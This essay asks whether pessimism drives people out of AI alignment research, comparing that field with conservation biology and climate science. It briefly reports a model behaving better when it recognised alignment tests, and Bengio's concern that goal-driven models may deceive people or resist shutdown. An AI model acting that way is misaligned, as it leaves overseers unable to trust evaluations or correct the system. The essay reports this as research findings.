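John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy instead of problems that humanity must solve to survive. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He explains how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers:

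1. Alice and Bob join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its sensors mislead its overseers. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers.
2. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. Bob has some small but tangible results.
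3. Alice moves to technical governance. (She might instead have burned out or lost her funding.) Bob carries on, and funders keep paying him.
4. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it makes humanity safer. Other newcomers have the same experience, and the field fills with people like Bob.

A research agenda can shrink as a share of the field even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 50 newcomers a year start on hard problems and stay for two years on average, while another 50 start on easier ones and stay for ten. The field will settle at 100 people on hard problems and 500 on easier ones. If those working on hard problems become more pessimistic and stay for only one year on average, their share of the field will fall from 17% to 9%.

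Wentworth thinks some people also flinch away from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, works on the same topic as Alice. She realises that tampered sensors could hide the failures she wants to detect, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself that partial progress is still useful, or that future AI systems will do the rest. Unlike Alice, Carol stays in technical research, and she may never notice that she has given up on the harder problem.

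Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts and that they would find this unfair. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can often see how to approach problems that stump others. A physics doctoral student who expected AI to kill everyone replied that they would like to help. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, but they worried that they would end up doing the kind of research Wentworth criticises. His argument might therefore put off some of the people he wants to recruit.

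### What would show that he is right?

If Wentworth is right, we would expect people who start on hard problems to leave or switch sooner than others. We would also expect those who leave to understand the obstacles at least as well as those who stay, and funders to reward visible results more than important ones. MATS knows which mentor each fellow worked with, so it could follow up after three years and compare fellows who started in theory with those who started in experimental work. It would also need to ask why people left or switched, since theorists may leave because there are fewer jobs for them.

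The available counts do not settle which agendas gain or lose people when alignment looks harder. One tally of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences over several years found 657 on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. But theorists often publish on forums instead, and a count of papers measures the visible output that Wentworth considers misleading. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists MIRI's agent foundations work, with 10 staff, as closed in 2024, but MIRI's leaders made that decision, not the researchers.

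Wentworth's view of how hard problems lose people has some anecdotal support. In a discussion of Richard Ngo's 2026 essay *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS said the group decided in 2023 not to publish ideas that might make AI more capable. It worked instead on the theory of agents made up of other agents, and had trouble keeping people and getting funding. The member thought ACS might have grown if it had explored the hidden abilities of language models, but this is one insider's guess.

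MIRI's pessimism may have discouraged theorists elsewhere too. A researcher MIRI had supported thought that when MIRI lost hope, many people concluded that all similar approaches were doomed. Others might reason that if MIRI is right, nothing they do will help, so they may as well assume MIRI is wrong. People who think this way have a reason to choose research that would help if alignment is fairly easy.

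### When the easier problem is the right one

Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. A later reviewer of his *The Field of AI Alignment* goes further, calling much of what he criticises "correct prioritization by tractability".

A calculation shows how far that defence can go. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of a useful result on an easier problem and a 1% chance on a hard one. The easier result helps only if alignment is moderately difficult, and the harder result only if it is very difficult. If both results would be equally valuable, the easier problem is the better choice when the chance that alignment is moderately difficult is above about 5%. Someone can therefore be very pessimistic and still be right to work on what is tractable. Below that threshold, the researcher should switch to the hard problem, which is the opposite of what Alice does.

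A first step towards a hard problem can also be difficult to recognise. One commenter recalled that many language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and that when GPT-2 came out nobody could tell whether its stories about unicorns were a step towards general intelligence or just an amusement. The commenter thought interpretability might be in the same position. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. His pessimism about it is mostly about time, since he said it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

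Another commenter disputed the example itself, arguing that theoretical objections do not rule out a practical solution to Alice's problem. If the commenter is right, Alice may have mistaken the first serious obstacle for proof that she could not succeed.

Wentworth, unlike Alice, has stayed in technical research. By the end of 2024 he had given up hope that the field would soon settle on good shared methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, so he planned to do more of the work himself with one collaborator. *The Plan* (2025) describes their continuing research on natural abstraction, the idea that the world itself makes some concepts useful to any mind. For example, collisions between the molecules in a box of gas soon wipe out almost all information about how each one was moving. After that, a human and a superintelligence would both have to predict the gas's behavior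 from its energy, volume and number of particles.

The pair were still looking for their "next foothold". One reader doubted that they had made much progress and thought they were trying to build a general theory from too few examples. But Wentworth believes they already have a foothold. He may be able to keep going because he is pessimistic about other people's research and fairly hopeful about his own.

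### Do the grimmest people still follow the research?

In one Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a participant said that people who are especially grim about alignment don't seem to engage much with current technical research. The participant found this suspicious and thought humanity might well fail because nobody had developed existing ideas. One such idea is gradient routing, which trains a model so that particular abilities stay in particular parts of its network. A company would have to build it into a large, expensive training run from the start.

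Pessimists may have stopped following the research because they understand the obstacles. Someone who is sure that a method will fail on systems smarter than people has little reason to read about each improvement to it. The person who replied in the forum discussion put the chance of existing ideas protecting humanity from superintelligence without a slowdown as low as 5%. Elsewhere, a theorist reported explaining the main obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, most of whom did not account for them in their own work.

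Or they may have stopped looking, and so would not notice if the research improved. The reviewer who defended tractable work also cited a complaint by Alexander Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth had praised. According to the review, Oldenziel thought Wentworth did not make the effort to understand the research he was criticising.

Both explanations could be true of the same person. Alice understood the obstacles when she left, but after five years in governance she may know little about what her former colleagues have discovered. If Wentworth is right, well-informed pessimists would leave, and their knowledge would gradually go out of date.

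Researchers could test this by asking pessimists and optimists to predict the results of unpublished experiments. If the pessimists did worse, they would probably be out of touch with current work, though they could still be right about superintelligence. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks are exceptions to the pattern, since both lead alignment research at Anthropic and are deeply worried.

### Giving up on a method without leaving the field

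Interpretability provides the clearest published examples of researchers changing direction because an approach disappointed them. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) described spending six months trying to trace the mechanisms inside language models. Tan was optimistic at first, and worked on the problem at a hackathon and in the training phase of MATS. But the existing tools revealed little, and a search for the mechanism that makes one small model refuse requests found almost nothing of interest.

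Tan concluded that the insides of models are too messy for current theories to explain, and moved to studying models' behaviour through experiments. Besides pessimism about the method, Tan mentioned a shortage of good mentors and collaborators and a lack of enthusiasm for the mathematics. Tan stayed in safety research, and took another MATS placement next, but felt conflicted about leaving interpretability just as other people were becoming more excited about it.

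A whole team made a similar move in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to interpret. It had measured how accurately the pieces reproduced the original activity, but did not know what a better score meant for safety. When the team tested the tools on practical tasks, they fell short of some of its expectations. For example, they mostly failed to help classifiers handle unfamiliar data.

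The team now chooses a goal that would help AGI go well, then a task on current models that measures progress towards it. Its main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour rate on some alignment tests was 0%, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition by changing the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The method that worked best was simple and did not require a full understanding of the model.

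The team was changing direction partly out of disappointment, but also because more capable models had given it more interesting behaviour to study. It particularly valued work that could produce results within two to five years, in case AGI came soon. Google DeepMind still calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. According to the same interview, interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, so many people could face the same choice.

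Wentworth might see this as a retreat to easier problems, while the team sees its tasks as a way to avoid fooling itself. The team acknowledges that researchers can get better at a task without getting closer to the real goal, and advises them to keep checking for this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related criticism, that a tool can be useful without helping anyone understand the model.

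In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argued that mechanistic interpretability rests on a flawed assumption. They noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more research on it only a month after Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back. A researcher discouraged at one company could therefore have found another that still wanted this work.

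### Why work on current models grew

Factors other than pessimism can explain the rise of research on current models. In *What just happened?*, Ngo traces it partly to Paul Christiano's argument that developers might reach AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. If so, researchers could start working on AGI alignment immediately, using the methods of the time.

Around 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising systems more capable than people. According to Ngo, the engineering that followed had little to do with the theory behind these proposals. Researchers trained language models on human ratings as a first step towards better oversight, but mostly went no further. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and says neither got very far.

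Ngo thinks people wanted to do something that felt important, and that money, prestige and closeness to power made some arguments more attractive than they should have been. He includes himself in this criticism, having worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He does not blame despair, and if he is right, the work would probably have grown even if everyone had been confident about alignment. His account is contested, though, and he is using it to promote a different kind of research.

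In 2023 Ngo objected to people calling technical progress hopeless. He is now much more critical of mainstream alignment research, but this has made him keener on theory. He thinks agent foundations could help align AI systems that companies build in the usual way, and suspects that many researchers would think more clearly if they panicked less about short timelines. Low confidence in mainstream research can therefore lead people to work on theory, provided they think there is time for it.

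### When the agenda comes before the hope

Yoshua Bengio became more optimistic after he started working on the problem. Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix it. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He attributed this to his research at LawZero, which he launched in June 2025.

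LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Most companies train their models to achieve goals or please users, which he thinks can lead the models to deceive people or resist shutdown. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only make honest predictions about the world, with probabilities. Developers could use it to check what more autonomous systems planned to do. Bengio told Goldman he was increasingly confident that this could work within "a reasonable number of years", though he admitted that few other people who worried about catastrophe shared his optimism. He also thinks a technical solution would not be enough if the wrong people controlled it.

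Bengio took up safety research without feeling hopeful, and finding an agenda he believed in gave him hope. His role may colour his account, since an organisation that needs donors and staff benefits from a confident founder. Even so, his account suggests that optimism, like pessimism, can develop after someone takes up the work. Surveying LawZero's other researchers about their outlook in their first week and again a year later could show whether they had the same experience.

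## What happened to climate scientists and conservation biologists?

Many climate scientists and conservation biologists keep working even though they expect the world to miss its main environmental goals. A sizeable minority of conservationists report serious distress, but it is more closely linked to their jobs and temperament than to pessimism about nature. Neither field has good data on how many people left or never joined because of pessimism. The comparison with alignment is also imperfect, because partial success is very valuable in climate policy and conservation but may be much less valuable in alignment.

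### A field that never expected to win outright

Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, described the new field as a crisis discipline, in which people must act before they know all the facts. He wrote that it relates to biology as surgery relates to physiology. For example, the Indonesian government had to choose sites for national parks in western New Guinea quickly, because loggers and settlers were moving in. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas that advisers recommended. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981, and within a few years development had ruled out all but minor changes.

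Soulé wrote that conservationists could not restore nature to its original state, because population growth, politics and technology were all working against them. But they could slow the losses, and small changes in the rate of loss have large effects over time. Suppose a region has 10,000 species and loses 1% of those remaining each year. After a century, about 3,700 will be left. If conservationists halve that rate, about 6,100 will be left.

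He also told readers that the work was fascinating and could be gratifying. In the terms of fear-appeal research, he described a severe threat and then gave people reasons to believe their efforts would help.

The field has since grown to include its own society, many journals and thousands of professionals, according to Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Soule 1985* (2021). Kareiva and Marvier (2012) agreed that it was still a crisis discipline but stressed that it had become evidence-based.

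### The argument over gloom

By 2010 some conservationists thought their colleagues had become too gloomy. In *The Culture of Conservation Biologists* (2010), Swaisgood and Sheppard warned that a "culture of hopelessness" would affect whom the field recruited. They explained how in a 2014 Mongabay interview, *Why conservationists need a little hope*.

Ron Swaisgood imagined a hard-working student who wants to make the world a better place. Surrounded by professionals who constantly complain that nothing can be done, she leaves for a cause where her effort might count, such as cancer research. James Sheppard described a downward spiral in which a negative culture attracts pessimists, who make the culture more negative and attract more pessimists. The field loses people if Swaisgood is right, but it may stay the same size and become gloomier if Sheppard is right.

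Swaisgood and Sheppard's remedy was "structured hope". Conferences would hold sessions on successes, journals would ask authors how their work might improve a species' prospects, and courses would give students a balanced picture. Swaisgood and Sheppard thought conservationists would forget to be hopeful without such professional rituals. Swaisgood wanted to show people that their actions would leave nature better off than if they did nothing, but he did not want anyone to claim that nature was doing well.

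Conservation has had real successes. The last wild California condors went into captivity in the 1980s, and conservationists have since returned the species to California, Arizona and Mexico. The white rhino recovered from about 50 animals to about 20,000, though poachers were again killing large numbers by the time of the interview.

The idea grew into a movement, and in April 2017 Earth Optimism events around the world celebrated conservation successes. The one in Washington had more than 300 presentations (Knowlton, 2018, *Earth Optimism*). The conservation scientist Andrew Balmford said in a University of Cambridge announcement that "you will never motivate people by just giving them bad news". In *Doom and gloom won't save the world*, Knowlton (2017) complained that scientists buried their success stories in caveats and so failed to learn how to repeat them. But Balmford and Knowlton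 also called unbridled optimism "foolish in the extreme".

More than 15,000 scientists signed a warning to humanity that same year. The group Conservation Optimism accepted that biodiversity was declining fast, but objected to pushing "the panic button" every 25 years. It wanted scientists to work on solutions and celebrate the ones that succeed.

Critics then asked for evidence that hope works. Kidd, Bekessy and Garrard (2019), in *Neither hope nor fear*, searched for studies of positive and negative messages in conservation and found only three. One found that people liked advertisements that evoked positive emotions, but did not directly examine whether the advertisements changed behaviour. Another found that frightening messages failed to change behaviour, but compared them with messages about feeling connected to nature, not with hopeful ones. The third examined policy documents, and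 its results differed between local and national policies.

Two defenders of optimism, McAfee and Connell, replied with theory from other disciplines. Kidd, Bekessy and Garrard (2019) answered in *Evidence is key for effective biodiversity communication* that this reply still contained no example from conservation. None of the three studies measured recruitment, so Swaisgood's story about the student remained untested. Harvard University's *Climate Made Scary* reports Knowlton as saying that many students approach her after talks on optimism to say how empowering the talks were, but students who found a talk naive are less likely to tell the speaker.

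The dispute is partly about facts. The Royal Society's *Conservation isn't failing* (2026) says that some populations are crashing while others are stable or growing, and that conservation has prevented some extinctions. The Rewilding Institute's *Tales of earthly doom and catastrophe* argues that biodiversity loss is serious but that the data do not support claims of a global wildlife collapse. A conservationist who has become too pessimistic can check these claims against animal counts, but alignment researchers have no comparable record of how people fared with superintelligent systems.

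### Did the gloom attract pessimists?

The best available evidence suggests that conservation professionals are more optimistic than other people, whereas a strong version of Sheppard's spiral should by now have filled the field with people of a gloomy temperament. *Increased dispositional optimism in conservation professionals* (Papworth, Thomas and Turvey, 2019) measured general optimism about life with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The 171 British conservation professionals averaged 15.2, and a comparison group of 256 other British residents averaged 13.5, a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

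The comparison group was not ideal, because most of its members came from a survey about gardening. Earlier British studies found averages of 13.9 and 14.7, which would reduce the gap to between 0.5 and 1.3 points. Even so, there is no sign that pessimists were unusually common in conservation.

Papworth and colleagues suggested two explanations. Conservation may attract optimists, or pessimists may leave early in their careers. If pessimists left gradually, people with long careers should be more optimistic than newcomers, but the researchers found no such pattern. Pessimists could still have left within the first year or two, because the survey put everyone with up to five years' experience in one group. The researchers called for a study that would measure newcomers' optimism and follow them through their careers, and alignment also lacks a study like this.

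They also asked 262 conservation professionals what had motivated them to enter the field. The answers, which could fall into more than one category, mentioned love or connection far more often than alarm:

| Motive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Love of nature, a species or a place, or a connection with it | 39% |
| Interest or curiosity | 19% |
| Concern about a particular issue | 18% |
| Early or repeated personal experience | 18% |
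| Wanting to make a difference | 16% |
| A need for people to do the work | 8% |

None of the five most common motives had a clear relation to optimism. The table also suggests why bad news might not make conservationists leave. Someone who studies rainforest birds because they love them still has that reason when the birds' prospects worsen. Fewer people probably enter alignment research out of love for what they hope to save, but many enjoy the technical problems, and that motive doesn't depend on the chance of success either.

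### Low hopes and high distress

The largest surveys of conservationists' morale come from one project that recruited people online between July 2019 and August 2020. For *Personal traits predict conservationists' optimism about outcomes for nature*, Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues (2022) asked 2,341 people what they expected over the next ten years. Many expected more public support for conservation, but fewer than a quarter thought the world would meet its goals for improving the state of biodiversity. Few were optimistic about even the local goals that mattered most to them.

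Conservationists had good reason for doubt, since the world had not fully met any of its biodiversity targets for 2020. People with 25 years in conservation were a third of a standard deviation less hopeful than people with five years. Pienkowski and colleagues think this may come from watching slow progress for decades.

General optimism, by contrast, did not vary with length of service. If both findings hold, experienced conservationists have the same temperament as newcomers but less hope for nature, which suggests that people lose hope on the job and stay. The evidence is indirect because the surveys did not follow anyone over time. People who entered the field in the 1990s may always have been less hopeful about nature than those who joined later.

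The researchers did not measure motivation, but they noted that conservationists keep working toward goals that many of them expect to miss. They explain this with a theory that motivation depends on how much people value a goal and how likely they think they are to reach it. People who care enough about nature may keep trying even when they think success is unlikely. Brehm's theory makes a similar prediction.

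Some conservationists who stay in the field show signs of distress. *Supporting conservationists' mental health through better working conditions* (Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a ten-question test of psychological distress taken by 2,311 conservationists. About 15% had scores suggesting moderate distress and 13% severe distress, though these scores are not diagnoses of mental illness. In Mongabay's *An epidemic of suffering* (2026), Pienkowski said there are no data to show whether conservationists fare worse than the general public.

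The survey is more useful for what it found about the sources of distress. The researchers asked about workload, pay, security, respect and other conditions, and combined the answers into a score for how far effort exceeded reward. They then estimated how distress varied with each factor while holding the others constant:

| Difference between respondents | Difference in distress, in standard deviations |
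|---|---|
| General optimism one standard deviation higher | 0.29 lower |
| Imbalance between effort and reward one standard deviation higher | 0.27 higher |
| Satisfied with own contribution to conservation, instead of dissatisfied | 0.24 lower |
| Five years in conservation instead of 15 | 0.19 higher |
| Constant time pressure from a heavy workload, instead of none | 0.11 higher |
| Optimism about conservation one standard deviation higher | 0.05 lower |

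Optimism about conservation was related to distress, but only about a fifth as strongly as the balance of effort and reward was. Pienkowski and colleagues concluded that employers could help conservationists thrive even when environmental trends look dire.

Early-career conservationists were more hopeful about nature than their senior colleagues but also more distressed. If pessimism about the outcome were the main cause of distress, we would expect them to be less distressed. A more likely explanation is that they often have insecure jobs and low or no pay.

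The strong result for satisfaction with one's own contribution suggests that people can bear poor prospects for their field if they think their own work is worthwhile. But the survey cannot establish cause. Distressed people may judge their work more harshly, and low mood could make people report both less optimism and more trouble at work.

Later research supports the emphasis on working conditions. Loffeld, Black and Humle surveyed 561 conservation professionals in 98 countries for *From burnout to engagement* (2025). Those with more freedom in how they worked, more support from colleagues and better access to information were more engaged, and more engaged people reported better performance. This survey, too, relied on self-reports.

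Some distress probably comes from the mission itself. A source named Graham told Mongabay that when people's identity is tied to a mission, a threat to it becomes very personal. Alignment researchers who organise their work, friendships and housing around the field may be vulnerable in the same way.

### What climate scientists expect

Climate scientists are also pessimistic about the outcome. Leading scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In October 2021 the journal *Nature* sent an anonymous survey to the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's latest report on the physical science, and 92 replied (39%). Six in ten respondents expected the world to warm by at least 3 °C by 2100, about twice the 1.5 °C limit that governments had said they would try to meet. More than 60% said concern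 about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress.

People who were distressed may have been more likely to answer the survey. Even if nobody who ignored it felt any distress, about a quarter of all the authors surveyed would still have felt it.

*The Guardian* ran a bigger survey in 2024. It contacted 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018, and 380 (45%) replied. Almost 80% expected at least 2.5 °C of warming, and only 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5 °C. Many said they felt hopeless, angry or afraid. Nearly three-quarters blamed a lack of political will.

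The scientists who write IPCC reports are among the best-informed climate scientists in the world, and they do this work unpaid on top of their normal jobs. Their participation shows that people can hold grim expectations and still volunteer for extra work. But the surveys missed anyone who had refused the work or left science because it seemed pointless.

For *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (2017), Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed a small group of Australian climate scientists about their feelings. The scientists were strained by fear for the future and by attacks from people who deny climate change. To cope, they emphasised being dispassionate, suppressed painful emotions, joked, and switched off from the subject outside work. Head and Harada interpret this distance as emotional labour, effort that lets people keep doing the job. Too much distance might also stop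 scientists from conveying how worried they are, which is the complaint Yudkowsky makes about years of trying not to alarm people.

### Protest, and a proposal to stop work

Some scientists have responded to political failure by becoming activists. *Climate change engagement of scientists* (Fabian Dablander and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 9,220 researchers in 115 countries. They came from every discipline, so most were not climate scientists. About 29% had taken part in climate advocacy, 23% in legal protests and 10% in civil disobedience. These shares are probably too high for scientists in general, since people who care about the climate had more reason to answer.

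The researchers proposed that scientists pass through two stages. They must first become willing to act, which is harder if they doubt that activism works or feel it is not their role, and then overcome practical obstacles, such as a lack of time or not knowing any activist groups. Doubt about whether their efforts will work can therefore discourage scientists from protesting as well as from doing research, and those who have lost faith in politicians will not necessarily have more faith in protest.

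Most of them added activism to their research careers rather than leaving research. Even the best-known departure, James Hansen's, was only partial. He retired from NASA in 2013, after decades of climate research there, so that he could campaign and support lawsuits more freely. He then moved to Columbia University and kept publishing research, so a count of resignations would wrongly include him among the scientists who left the field.

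Scientists can also lose their jobs because of activism. In December 2022, Rose Abramoff, an earth scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, interrupted a session at a large geophysics conference to urge colleagues to join protests. The laboratory dismissed her soon afterwards, so it would be wrong to count her among the people who left climate science out of despair.

The most radical proposal came from Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White in *The tragedy of climate change science*, published online at the end of 2021. They argued that governments had broken an unwritten contract in which society funds science and acts on the findings. Governments accepted the evidence on climate change, but emissions kept rising. During the covid pandemic, by contrast, they took drastic action on far less settled science.

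Glavovic and his colleagues considered three options:

1. Scientists could carry on as before and hope that more evidence would eventually produce action. 
2. They could do more social science and advocacy, to find out why governments were not acting and press them to change.
3. They could stop research that merely documents warming and the failure to adapt to it, until governments met their responsibilities.

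"The Tragedy of Climate Change Science", a 2021 paper by Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White, considered three options for climate scientists. It rejected the first two as untenable and called the third, a moratorium on climate change research, unpalatable but necessary. The moratorium would include a halt to further IPCC assessments. Glavovic was an IPCC author and finished his work on its 2022 report.

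The main objection to the moratorium is that a strike works only when the other side needs the labour, and governments willing to ignore climate scientists would hardly miss them. A government that finds the warnings inconvenient may be glad when they stop. Coastal towns, farmers and aid agencies would suffer more, because they use the research to prepare for floods, droughts and heat. Supporters could answer that the moratorium would spare this practical work and stop only research that documents the problem again, but the same measurements often serve both purposes.

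Climate scientists did not stop their research. The IPCC published its remaining reports and began a new round of assessments in 2023. The proposal is still a clear example of how pessimism about institutions can become a reason to leave research. Its supporters thought more research would make no difference because governments would not act, not because they doubted the science or their own ability.

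Alignment researchers could make the same argument about AI companies, but a strike would have different effects. An AI company needs some safety work to release products that customers and regulators will accept, so its researchers may have more bargaining power than climate scientists. But the company could replace them with less careful people or release the products anyway.

### Who left, and who never came?

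Exits and enrolment would be better evidence of pessimism's effects than distress is, but the data on them are poor. Surveys of conservationists and IPCC authors have the same survivorship bias as surveys of alignment researchers.

Comparing distress among newcomers and veterans is a weak substitute for data on who leaves. Suppose 40 of 100 new conservationists are distressed. If half of them and a tenth of the others leave within ten years, 74 people remain, 20 of them distressed. The share falls from 40% to 27% even though nobody feels better. The lower distress among experienced conservationists could therefore mean that people learn to cope, that their jobs improve, or that the most distressed people left.

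Enrolment figures would also be hard to interpret, because applications for conservation degrees depend on tuition fees, the job market, television programmes about wildlife and the number of courses on offer. A rise after an alarming report would show that alarm attracts students only if it was larger than the rise in similar subjects, such as zoology. Even then, students who enrol might not find work in the field, since there are far fewer secure conservation jobs than people who want them.

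A university could learn more by asking applicants about their outlook and following them for several years, as MATS could do with its applicants. Researchers could also compare departments to see whether hopeful students leave gloomy departments for other causes, as Swaisgood predicts. The growth of both fields shows that pessimism did not stop recruitment, but without such studies we can't tell how many people it deterred or drove out.

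### How far does the comparison hold?

Climate harm comes in degrees. A world that misses 1.5 °C can still aim for 1.6 °C, and 2.5 °C is much better than 3 °C. Some economic models assume that damage rises with the square of warming. On that assumption, preventing a tenth of a degree is worth about one and a half times as much when the world is heading for 3 °C as when it is heading for 2 °C:

3² − 2.9² = 0.59

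2² − 1.9² = 0.39

A climate scientist whose forecast worsens has more reason to work, provided the work still prevents the same amount of warming. If the chance of solving alignment follows a logistic curve as effort increases, a pessimist who lowers that chance from 10% to 1% has about nine-tenths less reason to work. Climate scientists who carry on may therefore be responding sensibly to a problem in which effort keeps its value, so their persistence is weak evidence that people would carry on with an all-or-nothing problem.

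Climate change may also cause irreversible losses, by pushing ice sheets or forests past points of no return, and partial progress could also help in alignment, by making a moderately capable system safe enough to assist with later research. But someone who thinks the first failure with a superintelligent system will kill everyone has no equivalent of limiting warming to 1.6 °C after missing the 1.5 °C target.

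Extinction is final for any one species, but there are many species, so saving the condor counts as a success even if others die out. A conservationist may see several clear victories in a career. These victories help people feel that their contribution matters, and conservationists who felt this way in Pienkowski's survey reported much less distress. An alignment researcher can publish a good result and remain unsure for years whether it helped make AI safe.

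Climate scientists and alignment researchers are also pessimistic about different things. IPCC authors mostly blame politicians, and they already know that cutting emissions would limit warming. They resemble a researcher who trusts alignment methods but not the companies, so their experience is weak evidence about people who think nobody will find a method that works. Climate scientists can also do their job well even if the world fails to limit warming, because a forecast of 3 °C may prove accurate. An alignment researcher's job is to find the remedy, so professional success is harder to separate from the outcome.

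Most climate scientists and conservation biologists do not work for the businesses whose emissions and logging they study, so resigning in despair would not slow an oil company or deprive it of expertise. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the systems they fear, so they must also ask whether their work makes those companies more dangerous. Pessimistic conservationists do not face that question, so they can stay with a clear conscience more easily.

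Job security may also keep some of them in place. A tenured professor can lose hope and still have good reasons to remain. Few alignment researchers have tenure, and many newcomers live on short grants. But tenure explains only part of the persistence in conservation, where many people have badly paid or insecure work. They could often earn more elsewhere, so staying is stronger evidence of commitment for them than for an alignment researcher at a frontier company, who may stay for the salary.

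Climate science and conservation biology also have methods that their members broadly trust. Ecologists who disagree about how to save a species can still agree on how to count it. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter and whether success on current models will carry over to more capable ones. A discouraged newcomer to alignment may therefore doubt the field's whole approach, whereas a discouraged ecologist would doubt only the politics.

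These fields' findings about working conditions should apply to alignment research better than their findings about hope, because the effects of working conditions do not depend on the kind of catastrophe being studied. Pienkowski and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies that followed 84,963 employees in various occupations over time. Employees whose effort exceeded their rewards were more likely to develop poor mental health later. An alignment organisation could respond by offering longer contracts and manageable workloads, whatever its staff think of the odds of success.
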